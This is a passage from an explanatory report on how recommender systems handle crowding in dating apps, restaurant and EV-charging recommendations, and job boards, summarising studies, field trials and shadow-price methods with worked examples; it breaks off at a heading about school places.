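| | Expected likes | Expected matches | Expected matches that a woman pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten men see Rin | 8 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
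| All ten men see Mio | 5 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Two see Mio, one sees each of the other eight | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.11 |

Ranking by mutual interest is much better than ranking by liking, and it produces the most matches of the three methods. But Mio pursues at most one of her three expected matches, and the other women get none. Spreading the men across the women produces 0.8 fewer matches but more than doubles the number that are pursued.

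On real services, people like Mio are those who log in every day and like back almost anyone. They score high with nearly every user, so they appear at the top of nearly every list.

### Effective dates

Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, studied this problem at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. Men there send most of the first likes. Every day, CoupLink's software predicts four probabilities and multiplies them to get the chance that man *i* and woman *j* will match if she appears in his list:

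δ(i, j) = λ(i) × α(i, j) × λ(j) × β(i, j)

λ is the chance that a person logs in, α the chance that he likes her, and β the chance that she likes him back. CoupLink's existing recommender roughly shows each man the women with the highest δ, with a few adjustments to reduce crowding.

Sekiya and colleagues call a mutual like a "date", although the two people may never meet. To allow for crowding, they replace δ with the chance of an "effective date":

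δ*(i, j) = δ(i, j) × [1 − e^(−μ(j))] / μ(j)

where μ(j) is the number of matches that woman *j* can expect that day, given everyone to whom the service shows her.

The fraction comes from assuming that a woman with several matches in a day picks one at random to pursue. If she has X other matches, a man who matches with her has a 1 / (1 + X) chance of being picked. When many men each have a small chance of matching with her, X roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and the average of 1 / (1 + X) is the fraction in the formula. A match counts as 0.95 of an effective date if her expected number of matches that day is 0.1, 0.63 if it is one, and 0.32 if it is three.

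Summed over all the men, one woman's effective dates come to 1 − e^(−μ), which is never more than one. The total across all women is therefore roughly the number who get at least one match, so a recommender raises it mainly by reaching women who would otherwise have none. Sekiya and colleagues chose the random pick for its simplicity and don't claim that people behave this way. The discount is too large for a woman who happily keeps up three conversations at once.

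### Limiting matches instead of views

An exposure cap would limit how many men see a woman's profile. But she never learns how often the service shows her, only how many likes and matches she gets, and the same number of views can bring very different numbers of these. Ten views bring Mio three matches and Rin 0.4. Sekiya and colleagues therefore limit what the views are expected to produce:

sum over all men of M(i, j) × w(i, j) ≤ q(j)

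M(i, j) is the chance that the service shows woman *j* to man *i*, and q(j) is her limit. If the weight w is 1 for every pair, the limit is an ordinary exposure cap. If w is λ(i) × α(i, j), the limit applies to her expected likes, and if w is δ(i, j), it applies to her expected matches. With a limit of 0.6 expected matches, the service could show Mio to two men, Rin to fifteen, and each of the other eight women to three.

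The method is a version of deferred acceptance, the procedure that assigns high school places in New York. Here the software ranks every pair by δ for both people, so if it considers the pairs in that order, no later man can be a better match for a woman than the ones she already has, and it never has to reverse a decision. Sekiya and colleagues prove that the whole procedure then reduces to one pass through a sorted list:

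1. The software sorts all pairs by δ, from highest to lowest.
2. It takes the next pair and adds the woman to the man's list if he has a free slot and she is below her limit.
3. If she has only part of her limit left, the software shows her to him with a probability that uses up the rest. With 0.1 left and a δ of 0.2, that probability is one half.
4. It continues to the end of the list.

They tested this on CoupLink's predictions for one day in April 2025, with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. Each man saw up to 65 profiles. The table gives the results per day for the best limits they tried:

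| | Matches per 1,000 men | Effective dates per 1,000 men | Chance that a man gets a match | Chance that a woman gets a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted liking | 40 | 24.1 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Ranking by δ | 123 | 57.9 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing system | 118 | 58.4 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Limit of 140 views | 103 | 60.5 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Limit of 22 expected likes | 105 | 60.3 | 4.2% | 9.1% |
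| Limit of 1.5 expected matches | 93 | 62.3 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from predicting whether the woman will answer, which more than doubles effective dates. Limiting her expected matches produces 8 per cent more effective dates than ranking by δ, but it reduces total matches by a quarter and a man's chance of getting any match by a fifth. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how realistic it is to assume that a woman pursues one match a day.

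Tight limits on how many men are shown each woman's profile don't help. In a smaller simulated market with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each man saw 25 profiles. Letting each woman appear in at most 25 lists gave no more effective dates than having no limit, because the lost matches cancelled out the benefit of less crowding. A limit of 40 gave 5 per cent more effective dates. The best limits restricted only the few women with exceptionally high match rates.

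### Two weeks around Tokyo

CoupLink used the limit of 1.5 expected matches for everyone in Kanto from 13 to 26 January 2026, and kept its existing system in Kansai and Tokai, the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. Sekiya and colleagues chose whole regions because users in the same city compete for the same people. They then compared the change in Kanto with the change in the other two regions. The table gives the differences in what users did over the two weeks after each day's recommendations:

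| | All women | Without the busiest 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per woman | +0.26 | +0.33 |
| Matches per 1,000 men | −2 | +3 |
| Effective dates per 1,000 men | +2 | +3 |
| Women with a match, per 1,000 | +3 | +5 |
| Men with a match, per 1,000 | −1 | +2 |
| Messages per 1,000 women | −4 | 0 |

Women clearly received more likes, but the changes in matches and effective dates could be due to chance when everyone is included. The gain in effective dates is statistically significant only in the second column, which leaves out the busiest 0.1 per cent of cases, where each case is one woman on one day.

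Before the trial, these women received 4.6 per cent of all recommendations in Kanto. They liked back unusually often, but after a match they exchanged messages only about a third as often as other women, so losing some matches probably mattered little. Still, excluding the women who lose attention under the method makes it much easier to find a gain among the rest, and the rest did not exchange more messages either. Because only one region was treated, the estimates would also include the effects of anything else that changed around Tokyo in those two weeks, so Sekiya and colleagues treat their significance tests as suggestive.

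### The best list for each user, given everyone else's

When a dating service limits a woman's matches, a man can lose his best recommendation for the sake of other users. Tomita, who works at the Japanese company CyberAgent, developed MODE, a method intended to avoid this.

Tomita separates two effects of recommendations on a user's expected matches. The direct effect comes from the user's own list. The indirect effect comes from other people's lists, which determine who else competes for the same person's attention. A list is optimal in direct effects if no other list would give the user more expected matches while everyone else's lists stay the same. If this is true of every user at once, the lists are mutually optimal and form a Nash equilibrium.

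The best plan for the ten men fails this test. A man who sees one of the eight other women has a 0.20 chance of being the match she pursues, but his chance would be 0.22 if he became the third man to see Mio. Nobody else would gain by switching after him, since a fourth man's chance would be only 0.19. The mutually optimal lists therefore show Mio to three men, and the expected number of matches that women pursue falls from 2.11 to 2.06.

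The man who switched gained 0.02, but the two men who already saw Mio each lost 0.04, and one woman now has no visitor. A service that maximised the total would keep him away from Mio for the others' benefit, which Tomita's condition rules out. The condition also differs from the single-user objective, which would send all ten men to Mio because it doesn't account for the competition between them.

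MODE searches for mutually optimal lists by repeated correction:

1. It starts from any set of lists, such as random ones.
2. It works out how likely each user is to be first, second, third and so on among the people who like a given person, if everyone uses the current lists.
3. It uses these chances to calculate the user's chance of matching with each person, and sorts the user's list by it.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the lists stop changing. If they start to go round in circles, it keeps the set with the most expected matches.

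Suppose a woman prefers Ken to Leo and Leo to Max, and that Ken likes her with probability 0.5 and Leo, independently, with probability 0.4. If Max likes her too, he ranks first among the men who like her when neither Ken nor Leo does, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. He ranks third when both do, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and second otherwise. If she looks at the *k*-th person with probability 1/k, as in the model by Su and colleagues, she looks at Max with probability 0.3 + 0.5/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.62. Software can calculate the ranking chances quickly because each person's chances follow from those of the person ranked just above, so it never has to list all the combinations.

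In simulated job markets with 75 candidates and 50 employers, MODE produced about as many expected matches as two methods that try to maximise the total number, and more than either when a few employers were very popular. About 10 per cent of candidates could have gained very slightly from a different list. In a market twice as large, MODE took a few seconds, while the other two methods took more than ten hours.

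Tomita also ran simulations with preferences estimated from a large dating service. With 200 users of each gender, MODE produced slightly fewer matches than the two slow methods. With 1,000 of each, the slow methods were no longer practical, and MODE produced over 10 per cent more matches than the other fast methods.

A method that truly maximised total matches could never get fewer than MODE. The two methods tested against it can, because one maximises a simplified formula and the other may stop at a solution that is only the best among similar ones. The results suggest that giving each user a nearly optimal list reduces matches only slightly, at least in markets like these. But the condition protects only the people who receive lists, so it does not protect a woman whom the service shows to nobody. MODE has been tested only in simulations, so there is no evidence yet of how users would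 respond to its lists.

### A trial in Taiwan

The earliest of these field experiments on crowding took place on a Taiwanese dating service. In *Prediction and Congestion in Two-Sided Markets* (2019), Chen, Hsieh and Lin describe their method for such a service, which they developed using data on about 379,000 male and 116,000 female accounts. They estimate how attractive each person is to each user, then subtract a "matching cost", which is higher for people whom many suitable rivals want. The cost comes from an economic model of marriage in which it rises until supply and demand balance, much like the penalties on popular jobs in optimal transport.

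On past data, standard algorithms recommended many of the same people to different users. The number of different people recommended was less than 30 per cent of the number of recommendations, compared with over 60 per cent with the matching cost. In about 35 per cent of its lists of ten, the new method included someone the user had liked, while the standard algorithms almost never did. Part of this gain may have come from using people's browsing history to choose candidates.

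Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, tested a recommender of this kind on a live service and report that it produced substantially more matched couples than competing algorithms. According to National Taiwan University's summary of the experiment, *Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (2023), the researchers divided all registered users into one group with the new recommender and two control groups. The new recommender showed a wider range of women and eliminated "superstars" who were recommended very often. The summary gives the increase in matches as "more than 1.2 times more", which could mean a gain of 20 per cent or of 120 per cent.

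All three groups used the same service at the same time, so the design has the same weakness as an ordinary trial of job advice. The third group faced little competition for less popular people while the other two were still competing for the most popular ones. The third group's advantage might shrink if everyone got the new recommendations.

### Trials in Texas

Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, worked with an American app that has about 800,000 active users and shows most of them three or four profiles a day. They found that matches use up users' attention. A change in the company's algorithm had given some users extra matches, and each extra recent match lowered a user's chance of liking another profile by at least 3 per cent.

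Their algorithm chooses profiles by the chance that both people will like each other, and subtracts a penalty for matches that would make users less responsive in the next few days. In simulations with 852 women and 865 men in Houston, it produced 42 per cent more matches than the company's algorithm. About four fifths of the improvement came from choosing better pairs, and the rest from accounting for how earlier matches affect users' responsiveness.

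The company used the algorithm in Houston from 19 to 25 August 2020 and kept its old one in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth.

| | Profiles shown, week before | Profiles shown, trial week | Matches, week before | Matches, trial week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 27,796 | 27,337 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 27,580 | 27,633 | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 38,931 | 38,234 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

Houston gained about 27 matches a day, or 27 per cent, compared with the other two cities. Rios and colleagues report an increase at least as large in a second trial in Austin. The company's rules fixed many of the profiles, so the algorithm could freely choose only 38 per cent of those shown in Houston.

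Almost all the matches came from showing users someone who had already liked them, and the new algorithm did this about a third more often. Matches from likes sent before the trial week fell slightly, from 415 to 403, while those from likes sent and returned within the week rose from 267 to 436, so the algorithm wasn't simply using up old likes. The old algorithm might still have produced some of the extra matches a little later, which a one-week trial can't rule out. In longer simulations, the improvement lasted.

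The Texas trials are good evidence for taking both people's interest into account. They provide less evidence about crowding, because the algorithm had no limit on how many users saw the same person, and most of its simulated gain came from choosing better pairs.

### Are users worse off with less popular recommendations?

Spreading recommendations means showing some users people they find less attractive. In Houston, users liked 39.5 per cent of the new profiles they saw during the trial, down from 41.8 per cent. In the other two cities, the share fell by half a percentage point or less. Users still got more matches. In Taiwan, by contrast, women were more likely to like the people the new recommender suggested, and men were more likely to get a like back, so a less popular person can also be a more suitable one.

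The men on CoupLink have a stronger case for objecting. In the simulation, the limit reduced their chance of getting any match by a fifth, and CoupLink regards that chance as important for keeping users. In the trial, the measured fall was only about one man in a thousand and could be random variation. Tomita argues that users notice a poor list more than crowding, because they can see their own list but not other people's. This is plausible, but the simulations didn't test it.

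Popular users also attract others to a service. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a study led by Musa Eren Celdir found that popular users help a platform produce more matches as long as they don't become so selective that less popular users think they have no chance. This is consistent with the finding at CoupLink that the best limits were loose. Services can also help users avoid pursuing the same people by controlling what they disclose about how sought-after each person is. Chiang and colleagues note that this has improved matching in one dating market.

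A dating service that wants to keep its users could optimise for retention directly. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that neither maximising matches nor sharing them out fairly will necessarily keep users. Its method, MRet, estimates from each user's profile and history how likely they are to stay. It then gives the limited chances of a match to the people whose retention would improve most, counting both the user who receives the recommendations and the people recommended. In tests on synthetic data and on data from a large dating service, MRet kept more users than conventional methods. The Kanto trial lasted only two weeks and the Houston trial one week, too short to show whether people with less popular recommendations leave sooner.

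## Restaurants and attractions: caps, crowding penalties and prices

A restaurant has a known number of tables, whereas a dating service can only guess how many matches a person has time for. Software that recommends restaurants, theme-park rides or charging points can therefore include capacity directly in its objective. Researchers have tried penalizing expected crowds, capping the number of people who share a place, lowering a place's value as more people share it, and giving each place a price.

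### A penalty for expected crowds

Christakopoulou, Kawale and Banerjee (2017), in *Recommendation under Capacity Constraints*, added a penalty to the training of standard recommenders. They first estimate how many people will use each place:

expected use of *j* = sum over all users *i* of f(i) × σ(score of *i* for *j*)

Here f(i) is the chance that the user follows a recommendation, and σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

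(1 − α) × prediction error + α × average over all places of ln(1 + e^(expected use − capacity))

plus a standard term that keeps the model simple. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much crowding counts. The penalty is almost zero when expected use is ten below capacity, 0.69 when the two are equal, and 10 when expected use is ten above. Beyond the limit, each further visitor adds about one to it, whether the place is a café for 10 people or a park for 10,000.

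Christakopoulou and colleagues tested this on film ratings and on visits recorded by Foursquare and Gowalla, two location-sharing services. They knew of no public data set with capacities or follow-up rates, so they chose values for both. In most tests, a place's capacity was the number of people who had visited it, and a user's follow-up rate, f(i), was the share of all places that the user had visited.

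With α = 0.2, the average penalty on the Foursquare data fell from 2.35 to 0.15, but the typical prediction error rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Visits count as +1 in these data, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. A version trained to rank places instead of predicting ratings reduced the penalty without making the ranking worse. However, the invented capacities probably helped, because they gave the model information about which places were popular. When the researchers gave popular places the smallest capacities, the ranking got worse as α rose.

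The formula also adds up everyone's scores, including those of people who would never see the place on their list, so the model can reduce the penalty by lowering a place's score for everybody, which may not change who sees it. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that a larger α didn't always reduce the number of overfull items in people's top recommendations. They also tried recommending each item only to as many people as it can take, starting with those with the highest scores for it. On film data, this worked better than the ranking version when popular items had the least room.

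### Caps, and value that falls with company

Gualdi and colleagues worked with two formulas for the value of an option that n people share. With a cap of m people, the value is

u(i, j) if n ≤ m, and 0 if n > m

and with gradual crowding it is

u(i, j) / n^b

where u(i, j) is the value to a person who has the option alone, and b sets how much company hurts. With b = 0.5, four people who share a place each get half its value, so together they get twice as much as one person would. With b = 1, the total stays the same however many people come.

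The second formula leaves out capacity, so the tenth guest lowers the value each guest gets by the same proportion in a hall for 200 as in a bar for ten. A cap accounts for capacity but not for crowding below it, so the tenth guest in the bar has no effect and the eleventh makes the place worthless. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (2026) sets a separate cap for each venue and counts a recommendation only if the venue is within the user's travel budget.

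Gualdi and colleagues tested their formulas on DVD rental records, recommending one of 2,000 films to each of 2,000 users. For an algorithm based on ratings, accuracy was highest with a cap of 14 users per film. With that cap, the effective number of different films recommended, a measure that gives less weight to rarely recommended films, rose from 11 to 155. Most of that rise follows from the cap, because 2,000 users need at least 143 films if each film can go to only 14 of them.

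The gain in accuracy came from correcting the algorithm, which had wrongly put the same films at the top of many lists. In artificial data without this bias, tighter caps only reduced accuracy.

A restaurant recommendation is worth less when the wait is longer. In *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining*, the chance that a customer joins a queue falls exponentially with the expected wait, so if ten minutes halves the chance, twenty minutes quarters it. A rule that always recommends the service with the highest expected revenue from the current customer can earn as little as half of the best possible total revenue, because it keeps sending people to a valuable service that is already busy, which puts off later customers. An algorithm that plans queue lengths ahead always earns at least 63 per cent of the best total. According to the same paper, the delivery service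 Uber Eats has described ranking restaurants lower when their pick-up times are longer.

Caps limit crowding at popular venues but don't bring visitors to empty ones. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulated three years of restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, using the recorded movements of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area. The simulation capped each venue's weekly visits at 1.5 times the number recorded for that week. The algorithms retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, so they stopped recommending any venue that nobody had visited in that time. Under each of the four main algorithms, at least a fifth of venues in every area lost all their simulated visitors.

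Weng and colleagues then added a bonus proportional to 1 / ln(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who had recently visited the venue. This bonus also shrinks as more people visit, but it favours places with few recent visitors whether or not they have free tables. In Boston, it reduced the number of abandoned venues by 54 to 75 per cent while lowering accuracy by less than 15 per cent. The main simulations assume that residents follow a recommendation on every food trip, so the effects would probably be smaller in a real city.

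### A price for each place

With prices, the software recommends to each person *i* the option *j* with the largest

s(i, j) − price(j)

where s(i, j) is the person's score for the option. It raises the price of any option that too many people choose until demand fits capacity. In the earlier example of three job seekers, Gita scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for jobs 1, 2 and 3, Hugo scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and Iris scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. Jobs 2 and 3 are free of charge, and only the price of job 1 changes:

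| Price of job 1 | Gita's job | Hugo's job | Iris's job | Expected hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.74 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.26 |

Gita leaves job 1 once its price passes 0.1, Iris at 0.3 and Hugo at 0.5. At any price between 0.3 and 0.5, each of them therefore goes to a different job, which is the assignment with the most expected hires.

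An assignment that fits the capacities has the highest possible total score if each person picks the option with the highest score minus price and every option with a price is full. This is because the total score of any assignment has two parts, the sum of everyone's score minus price and the sum of the prices of the places they fill. The first part is largest when each person picks this way. The second part can't exceed the sum of each option's price times its capacity, and it reaches that limit when every option with a price is full. At a price of 0.4, the two parts are 1.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2.0.

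The right price is the value of one more place. In the earlier example, a second place at job 1 would raise the total by 0.3. If job 1 disappeared and job 2 had room to spare, Hugo would move to job 2 and the total would fall by 0.5. The price has to lie between these two values, which are usually almost equal in a large market. Economists call it a shadow price. Planners can also use it to decide where to expand. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) presents a model for deciding how much capacity to put at each of several sites, in which a site's shadow price is the value of one more unit there.

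A price also makes each person account for the losses their choice causes others. Iris would gain 0.3 by taking job 1 instead of job 3, but Hugo would lose 0.5 if he had to make way for her. At a price of 0.4, her gain is too small for her to take job 1. Because the price already reflects Hugo's loss, the software can go back to ranking options for one person at a time, with a corrected score. *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (2026) uses similar reasoning without prices. Its method gives scarce items to the users with the highest relative reward and chooses plentiful ones by their absolute reward.

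An employment service can subtract the price inside the ranking without charging anyone, but Gita would then still prefer job 1. If people actually paid 0.4 for job 1, she would prefer job 2, and nobody would want to switch.

### Learning the prices from feedback

To set prices this way, the software needs to know everyone's scores. The textbook alternative is to announce prices, ask people what they would choose, adjust the prices and ask again. Erginbas, Phade and Ramchandran (2022), in *Interactive Learning with Pricing for Optimal and Stable Allocations in Markets*, point out that this takes many rounds of questions and that people can't judge restaurants they have never tried. Their algorithm learns the scores and the prices together. In each round, it

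1. estimates every score from past ratings, with a margin of uncertainty;
2. finds the best assignment within the capacities, using the most favourable scores that the margins allow, which leads it to try little-known combinations;
3. calculates the prices that go with those scores;
4. lowers all the prices by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is about the recommended combinations;
5. records how much people liked what they got.

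Without the discount in the fourth step, the favourable estimates would make prices too high and people would turn down good recommendations. The discount is proportional to the square root of a sum with one term for each recommended pair of person and place:

1 / (number of times the software has tried the pair + γ)

With γ = 1, a new pair adds 1 to the sum and a pair tried nine times adds 0.1, so the discount shrinks with experience.

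Erginbas and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best assignments grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds. By this limit, halving the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If people have to accept what they are assigned, the limit is about T^(1/2), and four times as many rounds are enough.

They tested the algorithm on 700 people's Yelp ratings of 300 restaurants, filling in missing ratings with a standard method and making up the capacities. It came closer to the best assignments than three simpler methods did. The tests assume that the software learns how much people would have liked a place even when they turn it down, but a real service would not learn this.

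A companion paper, *Interactive Recommendations for Optimal Allocations in Markets with Constraints* (2022), shows why knowing the capacities matters. One method it tests ignores them but records a zero rating whenever someone can't get a place. The method gradually learned to avoid crowded options and did reasonably well while capacities stayed the same, but it did much worse when they changed from round to round. For example, a restaurant that turns people away on Friday would get low ratings, which would count against it on Monday when it has free tables.

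### Electric cars and charging points

Charging points have become a common test for these methods, because only one car can use a plug at a time. Cokyasar (2026), in *National-scale scheduling of long-distance electric vehicle charging under plug capacity*, simulated 2.2 million long trips through the American network of fast chargers. When each trip used the stops best for it alone, plugs at 50-kilowatt chargers were busy only 14 per cent of the time. Yet 681 stations, 7 per cent of those used, had more demand than they could serve. Nine in ten of these were within 15 miles of a station with at least four plugs that was busy less than half the time.

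Cokyasar tried a penalty on overloaded stations, recalculated in every round from the current overload. On 25 small test highways, the total cost with this penalty was 45.5 per cent above the best known plan, compared with 19.6 per cent without any coordination. Once drivers left a station, its penalty disappeared and they came back. A shadow price has to stay in place after the crowd has gone, because it keeps the crowd away. In the job example, a price of 0.4 leaves only Hugo at job 1, and removing it would bring Gita and Iris back.

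Letting drivers reserve plugs in order of departure brought the cost to within 6.1 per cent of the best plan's. In the national simulation with 350-kilowatt chargers, reservations removed almost all waiting and added less than a minute of detour per trip.

Ambrosino, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reservation of Electric Vehicle Charging Ports*, simulated drivers reserving ports at real charging stations in Washington, Chicago and Manhattan. Assigning ports to all drivers together, rather than to one driver at a time, reduced the combined cost of travel, electricity and time by 2.0 per cent in Manhattan, 4.6 per cent in Washington and 8.9 per cent in Chicago. About two in five drivers were worse off. When the researchers allowed nobody to lose more than $5, the saving in Chicago fell to 1.1 per cent. Total gains were about 1.7 times total losses, so a platform could afford to compensate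 the drivers who lost.

They also tested shadow prices for a service that has to answer each driver immediately. The software calculated the prices from one simulated batch of requests and added them to the costs of the drivers who actually came. In Washington, the prices captured more than half of the possible saving, reducing what remained from 4.6 to 2.0 per cent. The prices did little for drivers who got no port. With 1,000 requests for 1,053 ports, the share served rose only from 93.8 to 94.1 per cent, whereas a joint assignment served everyone. This is probably because a price discourages other drivers from taking a port but doesn't reserve it for someone who can use no other.

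In two further papers, the prices drivers pay reflect scarcity. *Pricing Electric Vehicle Charging and Station Access via Copositive Duality* (2026) adds two charges to the cost of energy, a shadow price for charging capacity and a congestion charge for occupying a charger. In the simulations of *Stochastic Dynamic Pricing of Electric Vehicle Charging with Heterogeneous User Behavior* (2026), a slow station charges more than a similar one, so that drivers use it mainly when the faster stations nearby are very busy.

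### When capacity or adoption is wrong

As with New York's school caps, a limit on recommendations fails if more or fewer people follow them than expected. Even when the expected share is right, the number of arrivals varies by chance. Suppose a restaurant has 40 free tables and one in five people follows a recommendation. With 200 recommendations, more than 40 people would arrive on nearly half of evenings. With 160, this would happen on about one evening in twenty, but only 32 people would come on average.

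The best price also depends on how often people follow recommendations. If each of the three job seekers has only a one in five chance of applying to the job recommended to them, the previous best price of 0.4 gives 0.40 expected hires. A price of 0.2 gives 0.44, because it sends both Hugo and Iris to job 1, which can then still be filled if one of them doesn't apply. Even a price of zero, which sends all three there, gives 0.41.

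An outdated price can also do harm when demand has changed but capacity hasn't. Ambrosino and colleagues simulated six hours of car charging in Washington and added an internal price of $0.80 for each minute that a car occupied a fast port. At 4.5 requests a minute, the price helped the software serve slightly more drivers, but at 1.5 it raised the average cost per request by $1.07 because it steered drivers away from fast ports that were not scarce.

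Chiang and colleagues could set New York's caps by re-running the admissions process, but a restaurant or charging network has no complete record of who wanted a place. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating each user's f(i) as the share of past recommendations that the user followed. Ambrosino and colleagues assume that every driver accepts the port they get, and say field tests would need records of declined requests as well as successful ones.

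## Job boards and schools that show how crowded an option is

Caps, penalties and prices keep people away from crowded options whether or not they know those options are crowded. A job board or school authority can instead show people how crowded each option is and let them decide. Nobody then gets a worse recommendation for other people's sake, and the software doesn't have to predict who will follow its advice. But this only helps if people respond to the information and their combined responses reduce crowding.

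### Labels on Facebook's job board

*Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021) analyses three experiments that Facebook ran on its job board between March and August 2019. The board mainly listed full-time jobs that don't require a degree. Bhole worked at Facebook, and Fradkin and Horton are academic economists.

Some vacancies on the board got fewer than five applications in their first month, while others in the same area and week got more than 100. Late applications to a vacancy were over 65 per cent less likely to lead to an interview than the first one, though this may be partly because stronger candidates apply sooner.

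The list of vacancies normally showed each job's title, employer and age, but not the number of applicants. Some users, chosen at random, also saw labels. A vacancy with fewer than five applications carried the words "Be one of the first to apply", and in some versions busier vacancies carried a range, such as 21 to 50 applications. The three economists published the final version of their study in 2026 as *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*. Its appendix gives these results for all three experiments together, covering about 29 million participants:

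| Applications the vacancy already had | Average applications per 10,000 users | Change for users who saw labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 650 | +23 |
| 5–20 | 890 | +3 |
| 21–50 | 690 | −1 |
| 51–200 | 890 | −7 |
| Over 200 | 210 | −1 |

Only the first and fourth changes are statistically significant. The labels raised applications to the least crowded vacancies by about 4 per cent overall, and by 0.9 to 6.4 per cent in the separate experiments. Fradkin and colleagues could not explain this variation. The same labels had more than twice as large an effect in the third experiment as in the second, and changes in the users or the number of jobs did not account for the difference.

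The labels mostly led users to send additional applications instead of redirecting them from other listings, so the total rose by about 0.6 per cent.

The redirected applications did no worse than others. In the third experiment, users who were shown labels were about 2 per cent earlier in the queue, and employers opened 57.7 per cent of their applications, compared with 57.6 per cent for users without labels. The experiment was too small to detect an equally slight gain in replies or interviews, but Bhole and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than about 0.5 per cent in the share of applicants whom employers contacted.

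### Does a crowd repel people or attract them?

A high number of applicants may put people off because they expect to be rejected, or encourage them because they think a popular job is probably a good one. In the second case, showing the number would make crowding worse.

Fradkin and colleagues use a small model to distinguish what applicant counts reveal about competition from what they reveal about a job's quality. In the model, some people see a vacancy early, when they may know something about its quality, and others arrive later and see only how many have applied. If latecomers learn only about competition from the count, a low count should raise their applications and a high one should reduce them. If they also learn about quality, the pattern should flatten or even reverse at high counts. On Facebook, applications increased most at vacancies with fewer than five applications and fell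 at those with more than 50. The researchers also ran a survey in which people chose between jobs, and concluded that job seekers prefer to avoid competition. Part of the effect may come from the wording, though, since "Be one of the first to apply" also invites people to apply.

*The More You Know* (Gee, 2017) reports an experiment on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, with 2.3 million people who looked at job advertisements over 16 days in March 2012. A random quarter of them saw how many others had started or finished an application. This made them 3.5 per cent more likely to finish an application, but the effect did not depend on the number they saw. Gee suggests that having any information made people more comfortable about applying.

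The difference may come from when people saw the count. LinkedIn showed it only after someone had opened an advertisement, while Facebook showed it in the list of vacancies, where users could compare them. If so, a count in the list can spread applicants across vacancies, while a count on the advertisement mostly produces more applications. The two sites also had different users. Most LinkedIn members in the trial who listed their education had a degree.

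### The age of a vacancy

People can also guess how crowded a vacancy is from its age. Older vacancies have usually had more applicants, and the employer may already have chosen someone. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024) found in *Application Flows* that half of all advertisements on Dice.com, an American job board for technical occupations, stay up for a week or less, so a few days can matter a lot.

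In one version of the first Facebook experiment, the company hid the age of every vacancy. Users clicked on 3 per cent fewer vacancies and sent 1.8 per cent fewer applications. They applied less often to new vacancies and more often to those older than five days. An early abstract of the study, *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search*, reports a 4.8 per cent fall in applications to jobs with few or no applicants. But age is only a rough guide to competition, because some old vacancies have few applicants. When users could see the number of applicants as well as the age, they applied more often to older vacancies.

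### When nobody can see who is still available

A count of applicants doesn't tell employers which of those applicants have already found work. In the model by Arnosti and colleagues, each applicant chooses how many employers to apply to and pays a small cost *c* for each application. Employers pay to examine applicants one at a time, and learn that someone has taken another job only when that person turns down an offer. If each application brings an offer with probability *p*, and a job is worth 1, a person who sends *m* applications can expect

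1 − e^(−m × p) − c × m

The best number of applications to send is ln(*p* / *c*) / *p*. But *p* depends on how many everyone else sends, which no applicant takes into account.

The table applies the formulas to two invented markets. In both, half of all applicants suit any given job, and an application costs 0.005. Examining an applicant costs 0.05 in the first market and 0.15 in the second.

| | Applications per person | Applicants who find a job | Net gain per applicant | Net gain per employer |
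|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 applicants per 100 jobs, no limit | 72 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 140 applicants per 100 jobs, limit of 10 | 10 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 80 applicants per 100 jobs, no limit | 26 | 96% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 80 applicants per 100 jobs, limit of 8 | 8 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Where jobs are scarce, applicants put in effort worth half of a job's value to them to compete for it. A limit of ten applications each saves most of that effort and barely reduces the number of applicants who find jobs. Where applicants are scarce and examining them is expensive, employers spend so much on examining people who are no longer available that they gain nothing, and a fifth of them don't try to hire. A limit of eight applications makes both sides better off, although fewer people find a job. When applicants are scarce but cheap to examine, a limit helps much less.

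A fee for each application can produce the same number of applications as a limit, but applicants bear the cost. In the first market, raising the cost of an application to 0.036 would also reduce the number to ten. Employers would do as well as under the limit, but applicants' net gain would fall to 0.34. Tinder and Coffee Meets Bagel limit how many people a user can like in a given period, while the freelance site Upwork charges for applications. People can get around a limit by opening several accounts.

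Limits on applications may work less well in practice than in this model, because applicants in the model have no favourite employers and so lose nothing by applying to fewer. Arnosti and colleagues found that when applicants differ in skill, a limit can restrict mainly the weaker or mainly the stronger ones, depending on the market, though it raised average gains in many of their numerical examples.

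### Why full disclosure of school places can backfire

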